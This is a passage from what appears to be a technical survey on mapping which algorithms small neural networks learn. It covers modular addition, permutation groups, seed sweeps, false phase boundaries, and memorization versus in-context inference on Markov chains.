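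For deeper networks, the researchers computed Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids in a shape. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). With 100 seeds for each design at one, two and three layers, both attention settings mostly produced discs in the first layer and discs or circles afterwards. The method tends to miss small holes, and every disc in the logits that the researchers checked by hand was actually a circle whose hole the method had missed.

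By this test, networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention are almost the same, but networks that add the embeddings differ from those that concatenate them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* treats even adding and concatenating as one solution, because flattening a torus gives a disc and both shapes lead to the same circle of answers.

### The case for two phases

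Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but there is a good case for two phases based on their own measurements and the tables in *On the geometry and topology of representations*.

In those tables, the MMD between constant and learned attention is 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, more than twenty times the figure for phase alignment. The accompanying text calls this distance small, but the table labels it a very strong difference. For distance irrelevance, the MMD is 0.21.

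The disc doesn't explain this difference away. A network that used only the sum of its two embeddings would respond equally to a small change in either and score 100%. Zhong and colleagues' Model B scored 33%, so it must also use something else. The two findings are compatible because the disc shows where the 3,481 real input pairs land, while gradients show what would happen if an embedding moved slightly away from its learned position.

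An appendix to the same paper suggests that the extra ingredient might be a wave that depends on a + b, the kind of term the Clock needs. Some first-layer neurons also receive this wave, but only in networks with learned attention. The researchers conclude that attention acts as a weak source of nonlinearity, too weak to supply such a wave to every neuron. A phase alignment distribution records only where each neuron's response peaks, so it could easily miss the wave.

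Zhong and colleagues' experiments with isolated circles also distinguish their two reference networks, since only Model A's accuracy depended on the difference between a and b. The two networks respond differently to the same intervention, whatever the shapes inside them.

MLPs with joined embeddings have no attention, yet they have the low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance associated with the Clock algorithm. These scores therefore show that a network treats its inputs differently, but they aren't evidence of multiplication. A large MMD also need not mean a different algorithm. The MMD on gradient symmetricity between constant attention and the MLP that adds embeddings is 1.27, although both designs add their embeddings. MMD measures how cleanly two groups separate, and groups with very little internal spread can separate cleanly even when the difference between them is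 trivial.

The replacement experiment by McCracken and colleagues is the strongest evidence that the networks share one algorithm. Many transformers with learned attention still answered correctly when their first-layer neurons received only separate waves in a and b. At least those networks did not need the extra wave to answer correctly, though it may have widened the margin.

Another weakness in the comparison of attention settings is that the networks with learned attention had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of the others. These training differences might have caused some of the gap in gradient symmetricity. They might equally have hidden an effect of attention on phase alignment.

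The evidence is good that ordinary one-layer transformers don't run a pure Clock, since even the published example has the Pizza's disc in its first layer. The evidence that attention makes no difference is much weaker. Networks with learned attention vary widely on both readouts and overlap with the constant-attention group, which looks more like a gradual change in how much they use attention than a switch between two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues come close to this view in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, where they report that both architectures contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms later on. Training both groups with identical settings, then removing the waves in a + b and measuring the logits as well as the accuracy, would do much to settle the question.

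### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers also disagree about which algorithm networks learn for combining permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Studies of the same architecture on this task have reported different algorithms.

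*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, using what mathematicians call a representation, and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They instead found neurons whose inputs were nearly constant on cosets. In a typical circuit, these neurons test whether the combined permutation moves a given object to a given place, and 25 such tests identify any permutation of five objects. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, as predicted by the coset explanation but not by the matrix one.

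Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the matrix and coset accounts each described part of one structure. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, which the neurons' weights encode. All the permutations that send a given vector to the same place form a coset, so the cosets follow from the matrices. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm, and got results in the same direction. The interventions therefore gave only weak evidence for the coset account.

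As a stricter test, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network, and applied the programs to 100 networks. The programs run faster than testing a network on every input. The coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks and failed almost completely for about half. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks where it failed, many did differ from the proposed structure, although a poorly constructed proof can also produce a poor guarantee.

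All 100 networks had the features that the two earlier papers described, so a map based on either feature would have put them in one phase. The fuller description divides them. This also complicates a conjecture by McCracken and colleagues that approximate cosets will turn up in every task of this family, because the cosets may well turn up and still leave much of how the networks work unexplained.

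### Tests that work without naming the algorithm

Two papers from 2026 look for more general ways to decide whether two networks run the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva propose a test that doesn't require knowing what either algorithm is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Congruity measures whether two networks, X and Y, share an interpretation. To compute it, researchers make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether X's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variant or to that of Y, and repeat the comparison starting from Y. If the networks share an interpretation, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time, which gives a congruity near 1. If the variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

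Among their hand-built networks for checking lists of numbers, those with the same interpretation had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 across the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also tested language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a task where the model must work out which of two people received something. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier studies that had found different circuits.

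Using the score still requires researchers to identify the components that don't matter, which takes some circuit analysis, and to decide whether a value like 0.43 means that two networks run the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear transformation can turn each network's activity into the other's. A linear transformation can flatten a torus into a disc but can't turn the disc back into a torus. Their test should therefore tend to distinguish networks that *On the geometry and topology of representations* counts as the same.

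The other paper, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), is a warning about comparing circuits. It tested five Pythia models on a copying task, in which "A B C D" appears early in the input and the model has to continue a later "A B C" with "D". The team used an automated method to extract the connections that mattered, separately for words from four frequency bands and for a mixed control. Three extractions per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

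In the largest model, most of the variation that made the circuits look specialized came from the extraction process. Two circuits from different bands had on average 37% of their combined connections in common, and two from the same band had only 39%. Connections found for only one band were also useful for all of them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added such connections to a shared core, the gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the connections came from, depending on the model. The team also replaced the internal activity for one band with activity from another, and in the four larger models the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

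To check that their procedure could detect differences, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and it detected the difference. The method wasn't designed to find differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so their negative result doesn't rule those out.

Different circuits are therefore not enough to show different algorithms, even within one network. Comparing separately trained networks is harder still, because their parts have no ready-made correspondence. Bayat Makou and colleagues could swap activity freely because it always went back into the same model. With separate networks, researchers have to supply a mapping between the parts, and Sun and Toneva point out that equivalence becomes trivial if that mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

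### Setting the level before the sweep

No test is right for every purpose, so it is safest for researchers to choose the level of description at which they will compare networks before training any. They write down what has to match, which readout will measure it and what score counts as a match. They then check the readout on networks that ought to match, such as two runs that differ only in seed, and on networks that ought to differ. If the readout relies on extracted circuits, they also extract several from the same network to see how much the method's results vary when the network stays the same.

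After the sweep, they draw the map at the chosen level and again at the next coarser or finer one, and report which boundaries vanish, move or appear. For modular addition, the published results give roughly this picture:

| What has to match | Constant and learned attention | Added and joined embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract procedure: a few frequencies, each narrowing down the answer | Same | Same |
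| Shape formed by the inputs to first-layer neurons | Nearly the same | Different: disc and torus |
| Effect on the logits of a small change to each embedding | Different on average, with overlap | Different |

The level should depend on what the map is for. The top row is enough for knowing roughly how many frequencies to look for in a new network, but anyone planning to edit the network's embeddings needs the bottom row, because networks with the two attention settings may react differently to the same edit.

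## Designing the sweep: seeds, grids and reliable boundaries

After choosing a way to tell algorithms apart, researchers must decide which networks to train. Networks trained with identical settings can learn different algorithms when their seeds differ, so each point on a map represents a probability for each algorithm. A sweep estimates these probabilities from a limited number of runs, and its design determines how reliable the map's boundaries are.

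### What to vary, and how to space it

Two swept variables are usually the practical limit. Twenty values of each already make 400 combinations, and a third variable would make 8,000.

Changing one variable in a sweep may change several things at once. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, a network of width d has embeddings of length d, four attention heads of length d/4 and 4d feed-forward neurons. Their map shows that the boundary moves with width, but not which of these three sizes is responsible.

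Settings that the sweep doesn't vary should stay the same across the map if possible. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) kept the learning-rate schedule and similar settings constant across models of different depths so that they could attribute any differences to the architecture.

How to space a variable's values depends on the effect the variable is likely to have. Going from a width of 32 to 64 may matter as much as going from 256 to 512, because both are doublings. Drawing widths evenly between 32 and 512 would put 53% of the runs in the last doubling and only 7% in the first, while the logarithmic draw that Zhong and colleagues used puts a quarter in each of the four doublings. Weight decay and the number of training tasks also tend to range over several orders of magnitude, so logarithmic spacing suits them too. Even spacing is a natural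 choice for the attention rate, which is a proportion between 0 and 1.

Researchers can choose settings on a grid or at random. On a grid, they repeat each setting with several seeds and count how often each algorithm appears, but they can't place the boundary more precisely than the grid spacing allows. With random draws, 400 runs cover 400 different values of each variable, compared with 20 on a 20 by 20 grid. But each setting gets only one run, so if a single Clock network turns up among Pizza networks, researchers can't tell whether its seed or its exact settings are responsible. A good compromise is to draw most settings at random and repeat a few fixed ones with many seeds, both near the boundary and well away from it.

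### How many runs

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows how misleading one seed can be. When models trained on addition were tested on longer numbers than they had seen, the results across seeds fell into two clusters at many model sizes, one good and one poor. A sweep that used the same seed at every size could therefore show either a sudden jump in ability or a smooth improvement, depending on the seed.

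If an algorithm appears in a share p of runs at some setting, the standard error of the observed share across n seeds is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many seeds. If the algorithm appears half the time, 10 seeds give a standard error of about 0.16, and the observed share could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. With 100 seeds, the standard error is 0.05.

| Seeds per cell | Standard error when p = 0.5 | Largest share that could plausibly go unseen | Runs for a 20 by 20 grid |
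|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 26% | 4,000 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 10% | 12,000 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3% | 40,000 |

The third column matters for cells that look uniform. An algorithm that appears in 26% of runs will be absent from all 10 seeds about one time in twenty, so finding the Pizza in all 10 doesn't prove that the Clock never appears in that cell.

Whether 100 seeds per cell is realistic depends on the size of the network. Zhong and colleagues used 226 days of GPU time for their whole project, although they expected a replication to need much less.

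### Spending runs near the boundary

Most cells on a map are far from any boundary, so running ten seeds in each is wasteful. Researchers can save runs by making a rough map first and then concentrating on where the label changes.

The 4,000-run grid has 400 cells, which can be grouped into 100 blocks of four. Training one network in each cell takes 400 runs. If a boundary crosses the map once without doubling back, it passes through at most 19 blocks, or 76 cells. Running ten further seeds in each of these cells takes 760 runs, for a total of 1,160. Using all 4,000 runs would instead allow 47 further seeds in each of these cells, reducing the standard error to 0.07.

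Physicists have automated the choice of which points to sample when mapping a phase diagram. *Efficient Construction Method for Phase Diagrams Using Uncertainty Sampling* (2018) describes a loop that starts with a few random points and estimates the probability of each phase everywhere else. It then runs an experiment or simulation at the most uncertain point, updates the estimates and repeats. *Efficient Phase Diagram Sampling by Active Learning* (2018) reports that a related method needed 20% as many points as a grid search for roughly the same precision. The method in *Active Learning for Discovering Complex Phase Diagrams with Gaussian Processes* (2024) balances closeness to the predicted boundary against uncertainty, so it also explores regions with little data.

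When a network is equally likely to learn either of two algorithms, the outcome of the next run stays uncertain no matter how many runs came before it. A method that always picks the least predictable point could therefore keep sampling that point forever. It should instead track uncertainty about the probability of learning each algorithm, which shrinks as runs accumulate.

The first pass can also miss algorithms. With four runs per block, an algorithm that appears in 20% of runs will go unseen in 41% of blocks. It's therefore sensible to keep some runs, perhaps a tenth, for random settings far from the provisional boundary.

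### When to stop, and what to do with the misfits

Training every network for a fixed length, such as the 20,000 passes that Zhong and colleagues used, is simple, but slow learners may be at an earlier stage than fast ones when training ends. Researchers can instead stop each run when it reaches a target loss. All networks then perform about equally well, but a fast learner may stop before it would have switched algorithms. Saving copies of each network throughout training lets researchers compare both rules afterwards.

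Some runs will fail to learn the task, and others will learn it in a way that matches none of the candidate algorithms. The map should give each of these outcomes its own label. If the map omits failures, a cell where nine runs failed and one learned the Clock algorithm looks the same as a cell where all ten learned it. Rerunning failures with new seeds until they succeed hides the same information.

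### Starting weights as the axes

Disagreement between seeds may come from a variable that isn't an axis of the sweep. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* by sweeping two properties of the starting weights.

Their network was an attention-only transformer (no feed-forward layers) with three layers of one head each. It received four pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one pair, and had to output that token's partner. The tokens' embeddings kept changing during training, so memorizing pairs didn't help and the network needed an induction circuit.

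A three-layer network can form three induction circuits, with the previous-token head and the induction head that does the matching in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues drew the initial strengths of the matching step in the 1–2 and 2–3 circuits at random between 0 and 0.6 and started everything else at zero. Training several thousand of these networks took a few hours on eight GPUs. Each network trained for up to 12,000 steps, stopping early if its loss fell below 0.5. The researchers labelled each network by the circuit that gave the lowest loss with the other two removed.

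The 2–3 circuit tended to win when its own matching step started strong. However, the 1–3 circuit seemed to benefit from a strong matching step in the 1–2 circuit, although that step isn't part of it, and the 1–2 circuit needed both matching steps to start strong. A circuit's own initial strength was therefore a poor guide to whether it would win.

The boundaries between the 2–3 circuit and the other two were very sharp, while the one between the 1–2 and 1–3 circuits was gradual. Musat and colleagues attribute the difference to competition for the same heads. The 2–3 circuit needs the second head to attend to the previous token, but the 1–2 circuit needs it to look for a match. The 2–3 and 1–3 circuits also need the third head to do different things. The 1–2 and 1–3 circuits can grow together because they share a previous-token head in layer 1 and do their matching in separate layers.

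A standard model of competing populations, much simpler than a transformer, shows why competition sharpens a boundary. Let x and y be the strengths of two circuits, which grow at the rates

dx/dt = x(1 − x − cy)

dy/dt = y(1 − y − cx)

where c measures how strongly each holds the other back. The logarithm of x/y then changes at the rate (c − 1)(x − y). If c is greater than 1, the circuit that starts ahead keeps increasing its lead until the other disappears. A start of 0.30 against 0.29 ends the same way as a start of 0.60 against 0.10, and the outcome flips abruptly where the two starting strengths are equal. If c is less than 1, the lead shrinks and both circuits survive. When training stops, the network contains a mixture that varies smoothly with the starting strengths.

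The same reasoning may explain why the 1–2 circuit depends on a competing circuit. Musat and colleagues tentatively suggest that a strong start for the 2–3 circuit suppresses the 1–3 circuit, which allows the 1–2 circuit to develop. Detailed training curves from 12 runs appear to support this.

Unlike in ordinary training, Musat and colleagues removed any change to the weights that did not belong to one of the three circuits after every step, so the networks could not learn a fourth solution. All three circuits follow the same algorithm, so the map shows different circuits within a single algorithmic phase. In a sweep with ordinary random starting weights, the map's regions would look like differences between seeds.

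### Does a new seed bring a new algorithm?

Small language models also develop different circuits from different seeds. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a model with 51 million parameters from six seeds on simple stories, some with a secret code that the model later had to repeat. Xu looked for heads whose output began to vary strongly with the code during training and found four to six per seed. These heads were all in the first of the eight layers with seed 42, but in the last three layers with the other five seeds.

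Xu then removed heads to test whether they mattered. In the seed-42 model, removing its own four heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing the heads found in the seed-271 model made almost no difference. In the seed-271 model, however, accuracy fell from 53% to 27% without its own heads and to 25% without the first-layer heads found in the seed-42 model. Xu concludes that both models use those first-layer heads and that the seed-271 model also uses heads in later layers. This overlap qualifies the paper's broader claim that all six seeds use different heads.

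Even that overlap is uncertain. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no obvious reason for heads with the same four numbers to do the same job in two separately trained models. The random control for seed 271 removed heads only from the last two layers, and removing any four first-layer heads might have done similar damage.

The algorithm may well be the same in both models. Xu found that the four heads in the seed-42 model attend to where the code first appeared, and describes the later heads in the seed-271 model as doing the same retrieval. However, the attention measurements come from the seed-42 model. On harder examples, with longer gaps and distractions, Xu reports accuracies of 66% for seed 271 and 33% for seed 42. This difference might reflect different algorithms, but the seed-42 model's accuracy on such examples also varied during training, from 94% at step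 800 to 22% at step 4,000, so the stage of training mattered at least as much as the seed.

Larger collections of models show a similar mixture of stability and change. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Previous-token heads formed after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps in all of them, but not always in the same layer. Trott lists five ways two circuits can correspond: in their function, position, timing of development, relationships to other components and location in the space of possible weights. Circuits must at least share a function to count as the same. By that standard, these heads are probably the same component in different places, although Trott measured only where they attend, not how they affect predictions.

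Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns across 50 retrainings of each of their smaller models. In one eight-layer model, they matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of another run. The average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5, so a map that relies on particular middle-layer heads will be especially sensitive to the seed.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the strongest case that only the circuit changes between seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, on one seed of a small Pythia model. It failed completely on another seed, but after a single rotation of that seed's activity it worked almost as well as on the first. This is good evidence that the seeds represent similar information in different coordinates, but weaker evidence that they process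 it in the same steps. In a smaller bracket-matching model, McCann used one seed to predict how much each component of another would matter, and the predictions correlated only moderately with the measurements (0.52 to 0.69).

Models trained with different seeds can also differ in their answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes. Average accuracy was stable across seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size whose loss suddenly spiked. But models that differed only in seed agreed only moderately on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These models might use different algorithms, or the same one with different errors. Van der Wal and colleagues left the link to circuits for future work. Each seed also changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the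 training batches, so finding out which mattered would require a separate seed for each.

A seed may sometimes determine whether a model has a mechanism at all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which also uses ten seeds per Pythia size, links sudden gains on particular tasks to the model learning the attention patterns those tasks require. When this happens varies at random, so two models may differ at the end of training because one of them hasn't learned the patterns yet.

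These studies show that a readout should not depend on the layer or index of a particular head, because otherwise every new seed could look like a new phase. None of them shows two language models that do a task equally well by clearly different algorithms.

### False boundaries and how to spot them

Filtering out runs before plotting can make a messy map look clean. A plot with far fewer points than the study has runs is a warning sign. For example, Zhong and colleagues' main plot included only the roughly one-third of one-layer networks that had circular embeddings. Plotting every run next to the filtered version shows how much of the boundary depends on the filter.

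Tuning the training settings separately for each architecture can also create a boundary, because the learning rate or weight decay then changes along with the architecture, as in the comparison of constant and learned attention in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. But identical settings may suit one architecture and handicap another. In *Voltic* (2026), a study of memory in neural networks, a transformer's unexpectedly low score on a recall task prompted a second check of its learning rate. On harder versions of the task, the same transformer did better in every comparison when it spent most of its training on an easier version first. Poor results at one setting therefore don't show that an architecture can't learn an algorithm. Boundaries are most reliable when they appear both with shared settings and with settings tuned for each architecture.

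If training stops during a transient, the map shows an intermediate stage of learning instead of its endpoint. Zhong and colleagues might have counted their full-attention run as a Pizza if they had stopped it while it still showed its early Pizza-like pattern. To check for this, researchers can take a sample of networks from both sides of the boundary, train them for several times as long, and see whether any labels change.

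Applying a cutoff to a readout can produce a boundary even when the readout changes smoothly. Suppose a readout rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the attention rate goes from 0 to 1. A cutoff of 0.4 puts the boundary at an attention rate of 0.4, and a cutoff of 0.6 moves it to 0.6. If the networks form two clusters, with readouts near 0.1 and 0.9, any cutoff between the clusters gives the same boundary. A histogram of the readout shows which case applies. Zhong and colleagues drew one of their boundary lines using a cutoff of 0.6 for distance irrelevance, although they put the border between typical Pizzas and Clocks at 0.4. Redrawing the line at 0.4 would show how much its position depends on the cutoff.

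Hybrid networks cause a related problem when every run must get exactly one label. Musat and colleagues assign each network to its best circuit even if the second-best is nearly as good, so a network near their gradual boundary may contain much of both. A label can also leave out much of what a network does. In another experiment, they trained a five-layer transformer on a task that required two successive lookups, and it answered 94% of the test questions correctly. The four components of the textbook circuit scored only 59% on their own, and adding three helper components raised this to 92%. Researchers can detect such cases by comparing the winning circuit with both the runner-up and the complete network. If the runner-up is close or the complete network does much better, "mixed" is a more accurate label than the winner's name.

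## Varying the training data: memorizing and inferring in context

Researchers can measure how much a network relies on each algorithm if they can calculate exactly what each algorithm would output. They can do this in sequence prediction, where they have made detailed maps with data diversity, the number of distinct tasks in the training set, as one axis. A network trained on a few tasks can memorize them all and use its input to recognize which one it faces. With many tasks, it may instead learn to infer each task's rule from the input alone, which also works for tasks it has never seen.

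### Four ways to continue a sequence

Park and colleagues trained networks on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between a fixed set of states, and its transition matrix lists the probability of each move given the current state alone. Before training, the researchers generated K random chains. They drew each training sequence from one of these chains, and the network had to predict each next state. Practically every sequence was new, so the network could memorize the chains but not the sequences.

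The four strategies considered use either retrieval or inference, each with either unigram statistics (how often each state has occurred) or bigram statistics (how often each state has followed each other state). A network that uses retrieval estimates which memorized chains probably produced the sequence and applies their transition matrices. A network that uses inference estimates the probabilities from the sequence itself.

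If the current state is i, retrieval gives the next state j the probability

P(j) = Σ wₙ Tₙ(i, j), summed over the K chains.

Here Tₙ(i, j) is the probability that chain n moves from i to j. When all chains are equally common in training, the weight wₙ is proportional to the likelihood of the sequence under chain n, and the weights sum to 1. Unigram retrieval computes this likelihood by multiplying the long-run shares of time that chain n spends in each state in the sequence. Bigram retrieval multiplies chain n's probabilities for each move in the sequence.

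The formulas for inference don't involve the training chains at all:

Unigram inference: P(j) = (times j has occurred) / (length of the sequence)

Bigram inference: P(j) = (1 + times j has followed i) / (number of states + times any state has followed i)

The extra terms in the bigram formula keep it from giving a probability of zero to a move that hasn't happened yet.

For a small example, suppose a network has memorized two chains with the states A and B:

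| | Probability of A after A | Probability of A after B | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chain 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The sequence so far is A B A B A B A A. It contains five As and three Bs, which have a likelihood of 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.0039 under chain 1 and 0.6⁵ × 0.4³ ≈ 0.0050 under chain 2, so unigram retrieval gives the chains weights of 0.44 and 0.56. The order of the states is much more informative. Chain 1 rarely alternates, and chain 2 is over a thousand times more likely to have made these particular moves. The four strategies give four different probabilities that the next state is A:

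| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | 0.44 × 0.8 + 0.56 × 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Unigram inference | 5/8 | 0.63 |
| Bigram inference | (1 + 1)/(2 + 4) | 0.33 |

If the sequence came from chain 2, the right answer is 0.4, and bigram retrieval reaches it after only eight states. If the sequence instead came from an unfamiliar chain in which A follows A only 10% of the time, bigram inference would approach 0.1 as the sequence grew longer, while retrieval could never go below 0.4, the lowest value it has memorized.

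Retrieval can keep its advantage on familiar chains for a long time. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) calculated that, for 128 chains with ten states each, bigram retrieval gets close to its best performance after about 100 states, while bigram inference needs around 10,000 to perform comparably.

### From 4 to 2,048 chains

Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 states from ten-state chains. They varied the number of training steps and the number of chains, which they doubled repeatedly from 4 to 2,048.

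They used two measurements. The first tests reliance on bigrams by shuffling the sequence, which preserves how often each state occurs but destroys the information about which state follows which. If a network's predictions get much worse after shuffling, it was using bigrams. The second tests reliance on memory by giving the network a sequence from a new chain and comparing its predictions with the training chains and with an equally large set of random chains. If the network retrieves, its predictions should be closer to the training chains. If it infers, they should be about equally close to both sets.

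Together, the readouts divided the map into four regions, one for each strategy. To check the labels, Park and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with those of the four formulas. Networks trained on few chains ended up retrieving, while those trained on many chains for long enough used bigram inference. The threshold was near 64 chains. In networks trained for 839 steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of chains increased to that threshold, then dropped abruptly. Above the threshold, the networks did almost equally well on new and familiar chains.

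To study the areas around the boundaries, the researchers fitted each network's predictions with a mixture of the four strategies, using nonnegative weights that added up to 1. The fit was almost perfect in all settings. With 64 chains, the largest weight passed from unigram inference to bigram inference and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to bigram retrieval. Weights fitted only on familiar chains also predicted how the networks' error on new chains would rise and fall.

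That is good evidence that the mixture describes the networks' behaviour, but it doesn't show that a network contains a separate part for each strategy. Park and colleagues offer preliminary evidence on this point. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition matrices from feed-forward neurons when a network used bigram retrieval, but not when it used bigram inference.

The threshold of 64 chains is specific to this setup. When the researchers made the network four times as wide, bigram inference appeared only with 1,024 chains or more. They conclude that a wider network learns retrieval faster, since it should be at least as able to infer. When they reduced the number of states from ten to two, bigram inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has two free probabilities and a ten-state chain has 90, so 2,048 two-state chains have fewer free probabilities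 in total (4,096) than 64 ten-state chains (5,760). The amount of information to memorize may therefore matter more than the number of chains.

How the data is encoded also matters. When each token represented both the current state and the latest move, networks could count moves without first pairing neighbouring tokens, and the unigram retrieval phase disappeared.

### An earlier threshold in linear regression

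*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a diversity threshold on a different problem. Each task was a hidden list of eight coefficients. The network received examples, each consisting of eight numbers and their sum weighted by those coefficients, plus some noise, and had to predict the sum for the next example. It saw at most 16 examples per sequence.

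Two ideal predictors served as reference points. One assumes the hidden coefficients belong to one of the training tasks and averages over those tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is optimal here when the coefficients are drawn from the full distribution that produced the training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues defined the threshold as the number of tasks above which training on more sequences from the same tasks moves a network's predictions closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing the tasks would give a lower training loss. With fewer tasks, the extra training moves predictions away from ridge regression and towards the memorized tasks. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for an eight-layer network and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller four-layer one. Training the smaller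 network four times as long, for two million steps, did not change its threshold.

Making the smaller network wider or deeper raised its threshold, in line with the effect of width on Markov chains, but making the larger network wider had no effect. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but worsened performance.

### What the phases look like inside

Gibson and colleagues repeated the Markov chain experiment and examined the circuits behind each phase. They again used two-layer transformers and ten states, with 8 to 1,024 chains and up to a million training steps.

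Their first readout was the distance between a network's predictions and those of each ideal predictor. They measured distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

D = ½ (average divergence on training chains) + ½ (average divergence on new chains)

At almost every point on the map, the network was close to one of the four predictors. But a small distance doesn't always identify a single strategy. Early in training with many chains, networks were close to both unigram predictors, because both give fairly even probabilities to all the states.

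The other readouts came from the attention layers. One was the average weight that the first layer gave to the previous state. Another was the total weight that the second layer gave to the states an induction head would attend to. The researchers also computed the effective number of positions that each layer attends to. This is 1 if all the attention goes to a single position and equals the length of the sequence if the attention is spread evenly. The phases had distinct attention patterns:

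| Strategy | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference or retrieval | Spread over the sequence | Not an induction head |
| Bigram inference | Previous state | States that followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| Bigram retrieval | Previous state | Spread over the sequence |

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections that mattered, then removed all the others at once to check that the remaining circuit still worked. A few circuits needed small corrections at this stage.

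The circuit for bigram inference is a statistical induction head, which averages over all the matches it finds. In the circuit for bigram retrieval, which the researchers call a task recognition head, the first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers, and the second attention layer averages these lists over the sequence. The average indicates which chain the sequence came from. The second feed-forward layer combines this average with the current state to produce the probabilities for the next state. When the researchers took the average from a chain B sequence and inserted it while the network was processing a chain A sequence, the network made its predictions with chain B's transition matrix.

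A task recognition head can also learn bigram inference instead of memorizing. A stripped-down model containing only this circuit did so when trained on enough chains, provided the average was a list of roughly 100 numbers or more, enough to hold every entry in a ten-by-ten transition matrix. Gibson and colleagues also trained transformers whose second attention layer always spread its attention evenly, which makes an induction head impossible. All four phases still appeared when the width was about 100. At least two circuits can therefore carry out bigram inference, and a map that relied only on the induction-head readout would miss one of them.

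All four phases also appeared in every variant of the architecture and data tested, except the one-layer model, which lost both bigram phases. This fits the traced circuits, which need one attention layer to pair neighbouring states and another to collect the pairs. In a variant where most transitions were very unlikely, the training loss showed that networks had reached bigram retrieval but the distance readout did not, probably because the ideal predictor makes extreme predictions on unfamiliar chains that real networks don't match.

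### A race between circuits

Gibson and colleagues found a boundary at about 94 chains, which they call K₁*, between the region where networks only ever memorize and the region where they learn bigram inference. K₁* need not match Park and colleagues' figure of 64 exactly, because that figure comes from the error on new chains, while K₁* is where the induction-head readout crosses a cutoff at any time during training.

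Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, proposed that such a boundary arises from competition between two circuits, one that memorizes and one that infers. Whichever forms first removes most of the error that the other would learn from. Their proposal is an alternative to the explanation that a network infers because it lacks the capacity to memorize.

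They tested this on a simpler task with K items, each of which had one of two labels. The network received N labelled items, usually 100, followed by one of them again without its label. It could answer by copying the label from the context or by remembering it from training. In their simplified model, a feed-forward network memorizes labels, an attention head copies them, and the final score is the sum of the two contributions. Two numbers describe the attention head: β, how selectively it attends to the matching item, and w, how strongly the label it finds affects the answer. Early in training, they grow at the rates

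dw/dt = (c/N)(eᵝ − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/N) w eᵝ

where c is the average probability that the memorizing part still gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. Growth in β speeds up the growth of w and vice versa, so copying improves very slowly at first and then suddenly. Both rates are proportional to c. If the network memorizes the labels before copying takes off, c falls towards zero and copying never develops.

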